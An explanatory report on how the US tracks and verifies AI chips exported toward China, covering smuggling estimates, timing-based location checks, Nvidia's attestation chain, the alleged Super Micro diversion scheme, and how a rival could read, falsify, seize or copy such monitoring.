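# Monitoring AI chips in the US–China race: how tracking and verification could serve the other side, and which designs limit the risk

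## Why chips are monitored, and four ways monitoring can help a rival

AI chips are processors built for training and running large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips in dispute between the United States and China. Since 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China, and to enforce the restrictions it needs to know where chips go after they leave the country. Officials, researchers and Nvidia have therefore turned to tools that locate a chip, confirm its identity or record its use. Similar tools might one day let the two governments check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. But tools that monitor or control chips can also help the other side.

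### What the controls restrict

Both governments treat computing capacity, or compute, as strategic because developers need a great deal of it to train an advanced model and more to run the model for users. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the chip controls, sets out the American reasoning in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says that enough compute lets a state train models that help it design weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

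China's problem has been the supply of AI chips. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while roughly a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Most of those GPUs were reduced-performance models that Nvidia sold to stay within US limits. Beijing wants to end this dependence on American chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that renewed American sales ease Chinese firms' shortage for now but do not appear to change China's push to build its own chips and software.

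An export control is a legal limit on selling or sending goods or technology abroad, and the chip controls work through licences. For the most powerful chips, BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to China, meaning it refuses licences by default. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy for Nvidia's H200 and for comparable or weaker chips. BIS now reviews those applications case by case, and one condition is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive for use in the United States. More powerful chips remain under the presumption of denial.

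In November 2026 BIS tightened its rules for other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely points of diversion, meaning the movement of controlled chips to places or users outside the terms of their export. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The same rule covers chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of arithmetic speed. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units, so about 570 chips near that ceiling would reach the threshold.

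### From designer to user

Nvidia often does not know who ends up using its chips, because it does not sell to them directly in many cases. A server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo builds the chips into computers. A distributor may buy the computers in bulk and pass them to a reseller, who sells them to a company with a data centre, and that company may rent them out by the hour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a market with only a few large distributors but a great many resellers, most of them small. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each of these sales gives smugglers an opening. US law enforcement also has little chance to intercept the chips, because factories outside the United States make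 most of those that American designers sell abroad.

Legal responsibility also weakens along this chain. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current law, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. They must, however, ask questions if they see suspicious signs. Nvidia's accounts show how much billing and shipping locations can differ. Caro (2026) points out in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that in fiscal 2025 Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, 18 percent of its revenue, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent. Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices.

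The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has drawn the most attention. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), but other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a gap in an inventory does not prove that the missing chips went to China. Trade records show the route more directly, though on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in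 total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

### How many chips reach China

A commonly cited figure is that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner equates that to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips, which has a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Epoch AI also expresses the total as 660,000 "H100-equivalents", which weight each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. By that measure, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

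Epoch AI's researchers estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China in two ways. First, they added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Second, they multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by the likely volume each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000. Reporters can find these sellers because reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers can look for customers fairly openly.

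The two calculations share some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI puts it between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent that relies on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the 300,000 alleged H100-equivalents by those two extremes gives 3 million or 375,000, before any discount for false allegations. An earlier estimate for 2024 alone, by the think tank CNAS (2025), ran from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000, but it took much of its resale model from CNAS, so these two estimates are not independent either. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is strong, but the estimated total could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

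For years Nvidia disputed that its chips were being smuggled into China. On 17 May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that customers policed themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). Fortune quoted him as saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He noted that one of the company's flagship systems weighs nearly two tons. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR called this his first public acknowledgement of smuggling into China. He also testified that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, so he knew of the suspicion, though not of any proof, when he spoke in Taipei.

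Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of misleading the public. Huang answered, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. He did not say how many chips had been diverted, which McGuire considers the most important thing the hearings were meant to establish.

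### Enforcing a rule and checking an agreement

Verification means gathering evidence that shows, with stated confidence, whether a rule or agreement is being followed. Today the rule is American, and BIS looks for violations in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and inspections abroad. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the realistic aim is to break up large smuggling rings, since stopping every chip is impossible. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would add a requirement to verify chips' locations. China has not consented to any of this and has strong reasons to defeat it. The United States has to convince only itself that the rule is being followed, so it can keep its methods secret. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check smugglers sometimes evade is still useful if evasion costs them money.

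An agreement between the two countries would change most of that. Suppose both promised to keep their largest training runs below some limit. Each would then be both an inspector and a host, whose facilities the other inspects. Secret methods would be of little use, because a host would not admit equipment it could not examine, and an inspector who found a violation would have to show evidence that the other side could not dismiss as invented. The host would also refuse any check that exposed its military or commercial secrets.

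Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a way to test mechanisms that could later support international agreements. It could plausibly test the engineering, such as whether a chip's identity can be read reliably, but it probably won't show whether both countries would trust the system. A system that reports only to Washington and runs on hardware that only an American company can inspect may work well against smugglers but be useless to a Chinese inspector.

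### Reading, falsification, takeover and copying

Most of these tools rely on a signing key, a secret number that a chip or a company uses to sign messages or software. Other people can check the signature with a matching public number, which does not reveal the secret. But anyone who steals the secret number can produce signatures that pass the same check.

Attestation is a signed statement that a chip uses to prove its identity and what software it is running. A remote server checks the signature and compares the statement with the expected values. The statement can be trusted only if the key used to sign it stays secret.

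A hypothetical American-designed chip is installed in a Malaysian data centre. Once a day it sends an attestation to a trusted server nearby, which times the reply to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. The result goes into a database in the United States. The chip also needs a signed permit to run, which its maker renews every month. No chip has to work this way, but this example has enough parts to show four different failures.

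*Reading* means that the rival sees the data. Chinese intelligence could break into the American database, or pay someone at the data centre for a copy of the logs. Although one chip's entry reveals little, thousands of entries would show where American companies keep their computing power and how fast they are adding to it. A smuggler who saw them would also learn which chips investigators have begun to ask about.

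In *falsification*, the rival feeds false data into the monitoring system. For example, smugglers could extract the chip's signing key, load it into a cheap device that stays in the Malaysian rack, and ship the chip itself to Shenzhen. The device responds to the system's checks every day, so the database keeps listing the chip in Malaysia. This is worse for investigators than having no record, because the false listing gives them a reason not to look for the chip.

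Smugglers have already done this to human inspectors. US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with Super Micro put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to stand in for machines they had sent to China. One of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites an earlier press investigation, which found that smugglers who heard an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Copied labels can't fake a cryptographically signed reply, but a smuggler who obtained the signing key could.

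In a *takeover*, the rival seizes the controls. If it steals the key that signs the monthly permits, it can issue permits to chips already smuggled into China. If it gets into the system that sends out the permits, it can withhold renewals, stopping the Malaysian chip and every other chip that depends on the same system, including those in American data centres. Reading and falsification expose or corrupt what Washington knows, but a takeover can shut down computers that American companies and agencies rely on.

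*Copying* means that the rival adopts the tool for its own use, which requires no break-in. Beijing might tell the Malaysian operator that it may serve Chinese customers only if the chip sends the same daily report to a Chinese server. It might also build the monthly permit into the chips that China exports, so that Chinese machines in the same data center run only as long as Beijing allows. Washington would find it awkward to object to a practice it had introduced. Whether copying counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the monitoring. If the purpose is to verify a shared agreement, both sides should use the same method, and one that China could not adopt would be a poor choice. But neither government would want the other to copy a power to switch off machines in other countries.

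A tool can resist one of these failures and remain open to another. Encrypting the chip's daily report stops an eavesdropper from reading it in transit but doesn't protect against a stolen signing key. Dropping the monthly permit means an attacker has no permit system to seize, but the database is as exposed as before. Some protections also conflict. If the database stores only a yes or no for "still in Malaysia", a thief learns much less from it, but an investigator who suspects a false reply also has less to check it against.

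## Checking a chip's location by timing its replies

Ping-based location verification estimates the maximum distance between a chip and a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, by timing the chip's reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains how the method could apply to AI chips. It concludes that existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support the method with a software update, because they already contain security modules that can hold a key and sign messages.

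A GPS receiver could locate a chip to within a few metres, but GPS signals often fail to reach racks inside a data centre, and cheap equipment can imitate the civilian signal because it isn't encrypted. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration that cost researchers about $200. Looking up the chip's internet address is no more reliable, since an operator can route the traffic through a computer in another country. A timing check relies on the speed of light and a secret key inside the chip, rather than on information that the chip's holder can change.

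### One exchange between a landmark and a chip

1. The landmark server generates a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the chip, noting the time.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its signing key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark notes when the signature arrives. The time between sending and arrival is the round-trip time.
4. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's public number, to confirm that this particular chip produced it.
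5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The challenge has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Suppose a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to receive its messages. That computer cannot sign the challenge, so it has to forward it to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which adds to the time the landmark measures. Tampering with the chip's own clock doesn't help the smuggler, because the calculation doesn't use it.

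All of this assumes that the key never leaves the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, and they propose identifying a GPU by traits of its hardware instead.

### Turning time into distance

The signal has to reach the chip and return, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance a signal could cover in the time available:

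distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum and about 200 km per ms in optical fibre. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 4 ms, and the processing time is negligible. At fibre speed, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km away. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the limit would be 600 km. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A round trip between the two cities takes about 17 ms at the full speed of light and at least 26 ms over fibre.

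An error of one millisecond in the chip's processing time changes the distance limit by 100 km at fibre speed. If the landmark's operator ignores processing time, the limit is looser than it could be but still correct. If the operator subtracts 3 ms for a signature that the chip can produce in 1 ms, the limit is 200 km too short, and a chip outside the permitted area may pass. The operator can safely subtract at most the shortest time in which any such chip could sign.

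Brass and Aarne calculated two examples from measured delays between data centres. They use one-way times, so they don't halve the delay to calculate distance. A signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 ms to reach a landmark in Osaka, which puts the chip within 933 km at fibre speed and makes a location in China implausible. A signal from a chip in Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, which puts the chip within 4,848 km, so the regulator cannot rule out China.

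The first result changes if the regulator assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. The limit for the Tokyo chip then grows to 1,400 km, and Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the chip would fail the test even though it is where its owner says it is. Brass and Aarne estimate from some experiments with real delays that the light-speed standard might fail chips whose owners report their location truthfully in more than half of cases. Closer landmarks would help, and their example deliberately leaves out a landmark in Tokyo.

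Calculating distance with the speed of signals in fibre lets more honest chips pass the check, but it assumes that nobody has a faster channel. Radio and laser links can carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne suspect that converting a signal to and from such a link might use up the time it saves, and they doubt that ordinary smugglers would try this. The light-speed figure seems safer against a government with its own satellites.

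### Why a slow reply proves little

A reply can be slow for many reasons even if the chip has not been moved. One is that internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between network companies and often takes a roundabout path. Brass and Aarne describe data going from Moscow to New York by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, a route of 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. They also report that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a 356 ms round trip shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow does not rule out any location.

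A cheat can always delay a reply, by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Private fibre lines avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet, so they can bring the time down towards the physical minimum but not below it. Between Singapore and Shenzhen, that minimum is 26 ms over fibre.

Manipulating delays is more effective against systems that estimate a chip's location. Those systems convert typical delays into typical distances, so both added delay and unusually fast lines can shift the estimate. In a 2010 experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, Gill and colleagues used added delay to move a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. A regulator who asks only whether a chip could be in China avoids most of this problem, because extra delay enlarges the circle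 of possible locations without moving it.

An operator trying to hide a chip's location can therefore get an inconclusive result but not a false clearance, as long as the key and the landmarks are secure. Whether an inconclusive result helps the operator depends on how the regulator treats it. Brass and Aarne suggest a hard time limit. If the reply takes longer, the regulator treats a forbidden location as possible and investigates. This gives honest operators a reason to provide a good connection. They can also repeat the test, since congestion only adds time and only the fastest valid reply counts.

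### Where the landmarks go

The time limit depends on how far the landmark is from the nearest forbidden place. The southern tip of Hainan, the Chinese province closest to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away. A signal travelling at the speed of light would take about 13 ms to get there and back, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 13 ms cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The eastern tip of China's Shandong province is less than 400 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul would need a limit of about 2.5 ms.

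Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle. Suppose the chip that answered Singapore in 4 ms also answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, in 2 ms. At fibre speed, it is within 200 km of Kuala Lumpur, which excludes Singapore but still leaves part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. A slow reply to a third landmark would not weaken this conclusion, because its circle would just be too large to narrow the area further.

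Brass and Aarne think that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to check that chips are outside forbidden countries. North America, Africa and Western Europe would need only a few each, while in East Asia one landmark might serve only a single large city or region. They tentatively estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, forty servers would cost $120,000 to install and $260,000 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald estimate a much higher cost for the network, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip software. Both estimates are small compared with the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment alone, which is about $2.5 billion.

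The landmarks are a weak point because the distance limit depends on their clocks. A rival who took over one landmark could make it record a 4 ms reply from a chip that really took 40 ms, and a system that accepts the fastest reply from any landmark would clear that chip. Requiring fast replies at two landmarks under separate control would make this harder. Other systems combine many landmarks into an estimated position. Brass and Aarne cite Jiang and colleagues (2021), who shifted such an estimate by about 700 km by manipulating a third of the landmarks.

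### Chips that give no reply

The simplest way for a smuggler to evade a timing check is to keep the chip disconnected from the landmarks, so that it never replies, rather than to fake its location. Legitimate chips may also fail to reply. A chip in a crate, in a warehouse or on a shelf of spare parts has no power, and some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would miss any diversion in transit.

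US authorities have monitored that part of the journey by secretly putting tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can follow a box to a warehouse, which a timing check cannot do. But it cannot show where the chip is once someone has unpacked it, and agents have to choose the right shipment beforehand.

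Broken chips also go silent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million exported chips would go silent permanently each year even without smuggling. Investigators would need a way to tell these failures from thefts, such as requiring owners to register failures and keep the dead chips for inspection. They would also need a deadline for a new chip's first reply, or a smuggler could claim indefinitely that the servers were still in their boxes.

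### Nvidia's own system

Engineers have built a basic version of the timing check for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location checks based on communication delays with its own servers. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which Huang mentioned in his Senate statement, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

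That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many GPUs Nvidia has in the field. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a total nor a start date for the requirement, and did not say what would happen to operators who refuse. It also reports Nvidia's statement that attestation works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That would exclude the older H100 and H200, although both appear in the Super Micro indictment. The H100 prototype suggests that the older hardware could support some form of timing check.

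The timing method gives nobody the power to switch off a chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes this point in response to Nvidia, which had answered Chinese security concerns by saying that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. A timing check requires neither, but the operator must trust whoever runs the landmarks with the chips' locations.

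### Human inspectors and the Super Micro case

In a doubtful case, an inspector can visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with export records. But the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests that smugglers may have months to prepare for such a visit.

Federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Supermicro on 19 March 2026. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the charges. The men allegedly sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the final customer, while brokers sent the machines on to China. That company bought at least $2.5 billion worth of servers from about 2024 onward. More than $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025.

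The manufacturer's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, held up shipments and began audits. According to the indictment, two of the defendants worked to get the holds lifted, and one of them arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it seem the customer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas for the auditors to count. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that, according to the Justice Department, surveillance video showed workers transferring labels from real servers to dummies.

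These remain allegations. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced two arrests and described the third man as a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and its chief executive later said the men had deceived the company too.

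If the account is right, the replicas would have failed a timing check, since a dummy server cannot sign a challenge. But the check might not have caught the diversion quickly, because the replicas stood in warehouses, where real servers would not have replied either. If every chip had to answer a landmark within, say, 60 days of delivery, investigators would have had a reason to ask questions by mid-July 2025, about five months before the Commerce Department's check. No plausible deadline would have stopped the servers from leaving, given that half a billion dollars' worth allegedly moved in about three weeks.

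Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the identity of the people who receive them against names submitted in advance, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment runs. For a stronger check, they suggest screening serial numbers first and then asking a powered-on chip for a cryptographic attestation. They want private auditors accredited by BIS to carry out many inspections because the bureau has too few staff. But accreditation would do little good if the company under inspection could pick an auditor who would overlook violations, like the friendly auditor alleged in this case.

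### Timing compared with other methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five families of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes timing, GPS and methods based on network connections. The criteria were whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

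The researchers compared the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and timing, by simulating more than ten million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

This is good evidence that timing should come first when money is short, because the result did not depend on one favourable set of assumptions. It is weaker evidence about how much smuggling timing would uncover, since a cheap method can find few chips and still rank first per dollar. The ten million scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not observations of smugglers, and there is little experience of how often smugglers would defeat a timing system once they had reason to try. Feldgoise said that the amount of smuggling it would deter is unknowable, and he recommends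 keeping physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

Avellar and Grunewald rate a similar set of methods, limited to those BIS could introduce within about a year. They agree with CSET on the two leading methods but differ on others.

| Method | Effectiveness, per Avellar and Grunewald | Access needed, per Avellar and Grunewald | Meets CSET's four criteria, per Tavenner |
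|---|---|---|---|
| Timing checks | High | Not invasive | Yes |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Random return requests (CSET: mail-in inspections) | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Checks of export documents | Low | Not invasive | Not among the five families |

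The sharpest disagreement is over sending chips in for inspection. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If an owner has secretly sold 100 of 1,000 chips, a random request for just 30 has only about a 4 percent chance of including none of the sold ones. The burden on an honest owner is modest, since data centres already swap out failed chips and BIS could lend replacements.

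CSET objects to this method on security grounds, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge the difficulty. An owner could put the right serial number on a different chip or submit a replica, so embassy staff would need training to detect both. A chip could also cross a border within 48 hours, so Avellar and Grunewald want owners to use an established courier that records where it collected the package. Random returns therefore seem better suited to catching small smugglers than a group like the one in the Super Micro indictment, which allegedly had experience in moving labels. Requiring each returned chip to sign a challenge would fix much of this weakness, but the method would then depend on the same keys as timing.

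Avellar and Grunewald warn of a comparable problem with video, where AI could generate a false live feed of a data centre. They suggest that auditors ask staff to do something unpredictable, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. Like the reply to a landmark's random challenge, the response can't be recorded in advance. But this check is weaker, because generating convincing video in real time keeps getting easier, while forging a signature without the key is infeasible. For fixed cameras they therefore suggest adding laser scanners that monitor movement around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to deceive two different kinds of sensor at once.

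In practice, the two studies point to much the same system, in which timing checks would run continuously and a missing or slow reply would lead to a video check or a visit. Avellar and Grunewald's "High" rating for timing makes most sense within such a system, since they also say that smugglers can evade the method and that it misses chips in transit.

### What a correct location leaves open

Even if nobody tampers with a chip's reply, its timing gives only an approximate position. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Tech Times as cited by Voltgrid News, which corresponds to a third of a millisecond of round-trip time in fibre. The method therefore cannot reliably distinguish between neighbouring data centres. Brass and Aarne cite research with a median error below 10 km, but that result depended on an excellent spread of landmarks. This imprecision hardly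 matters for most export enforcement, which needs to establish whether a chip in Malaysia has gone to China, but it does matter if a licence names one building and the chip has moved to another across town.

Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. A timing check would return the same result in both cases. Physical smuggling is a large problem in its own right, so this limitation is not enough reason to reject location tracking, as the article does. But a correct location does not help enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

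The method resists some kinds of cheating better than others. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argues that software-based checks would deter large smuggling projects because the operator would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That argument holds if the operator must extract a key from each chip, but it is weaker against attacks on the landmarks, where a single break-in could let any number of chips pass the check. Brass and Aarne expect timing checks to deter companies that fear getting caught. They do not claim that the method would stop a government that does not mind discovery, though such a government would face higher costs and occasional exposure.

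An agreement between the United States and China would have to allow for such a government. American enforcers can put their landmarks in Singapore or Osaka because they only need to check that a chip is outside China. An inspector confirming that Chinese chips are at a declared site inside China would need landmarks near that site, where Chinese security services could physically reach them. Chinese landmarks in Virginia or Texas would be just as exposed to American agencies. Brass and Aarne note that landmarks in China would give more precise locations but would be easier to attack. Neither government could treat a fast reply as proof unless it was confident that the other had not tampered with the clock.

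## Who can speak for a chip: identity keys and attestation

A timed reply locates a chip only if that chip signed it, so the landmark server needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a real chip running unaltered software. Nvidia provides this evidence for its own chips by installing and certifying the key and publishing the values that a verifier compares with the chip's report.

### From the factory to the verifier

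Nvidia has published only outlines of this system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the details for the H100 by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, gives the company's own account. The two sources describe roughly this sequence:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into microscopic fuses in the chip. It keeps the matching public number and, according to Nertney, destroys all other copies of the secret.
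2. Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the public number belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
3. At each full reset, the chip derives an attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for this new key.
4. A verifier sends a random challenge. The chip returns a report signed with the attestation key, which contains the challenge and 64 measurement records. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software or setting it was computed from.
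5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has cancelled any of the certificates.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct measurements and compares them with the report. A single mismatch fails the chip.

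On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, a remote party checks the GPU's report together with one from the Intel processor beside it, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The remote party therefore has to trust both Nvidia and Intel.

If every check passes, the verifier knows that something holding the chip's attestation key answered a fresh challenge and reported approved software, but not where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out this gap and notes that the verifier must also trust the manufacturer's whole hierarchy of keys. Anyone who controlled the key that signs identity certificates could certify chips that do not exist.

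An outsider cannot easily inspect the hardware behind the signature either. Gu and colleagues read roughly 4.2 million locations in an H100's control registers, which hold its settings and status, with the protections switched on. Nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what each register does. This gives a Chinese inspector little reason to accept Nvidia's word, though it isn't evidence of a backdoor.

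### What a thief gains from each kind of compromise

A smuggler who extracts one chip's key can leave a stand-in to answer for it, as in the Malaysian example. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn of the same attack in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Each chip has its own key, so hiding the diversion of 1,000 chips this way would take 1,000 extractions. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers it economically implausible even for a state to probe thousands of chips in a laboratory, though that assessment would change if someone found a cheap method.

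In 2024 a researcher said he had extracted root keys from an Intel processor. Intel (2024) replied that the people involved had physical access to their test systems, which lacked the latest security fixes. This is a reasonable answer to give a cloud company that keeps its machines up to date, but a smuggler who owns the machine has physical access and can choose not to install the fixes.

A flaw shared by a product line is worse for the verifier, because the attacker does not have to extract a key from each chip. At a 2026 security conference, researchers presented a flaw in AMD server processors that let a malicious cloud operator forge attestation reports without physical access. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time. Until a fix arrives, the verifier cannot tell forged reports from genuine ones, so it has to doubt every report from the affected processors, including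 those from honest owners.

The manufacturer can often fix such a flaw with an update, which the verifier can then require. AMD disclosed an earlier error in how its processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. It said customers could confirm from the attestation report that a machine had the fix.

The manufacturer's software-signing key is the most dangerous one to lose, because its theft could lead to the takeover of a whole fleet, while a stolen chip key lets a smuggler falsify only one chip's location. Nertney explains that Nvidia writes and signs all the firmware on the GPU, and that the chip verifies it before running it. An intruder with the signing key could therefore make code that chips would accept as Nvidia's, but would still need a way to deliver it, such as breaking into the system that distributes updates. According to Gu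 and colleagues, Nvidia usually bundles some GPU firmware with its driver releases, so one corrupted release could reach every customer who installed it.

Attestation might reveal the intrusion. Altered firmware has a different fingerprint, and Nvidia signs the list of correct fingerprints under a separate chain of certificates. If a thief had only the firmware key, the altered firmware would therefore not match the list, unless the malicious code ran early enough to control the measurements. Nvidia would lose this protection if it stored both signing keys in the same place. Splitting each key among several holders would make theft harder.

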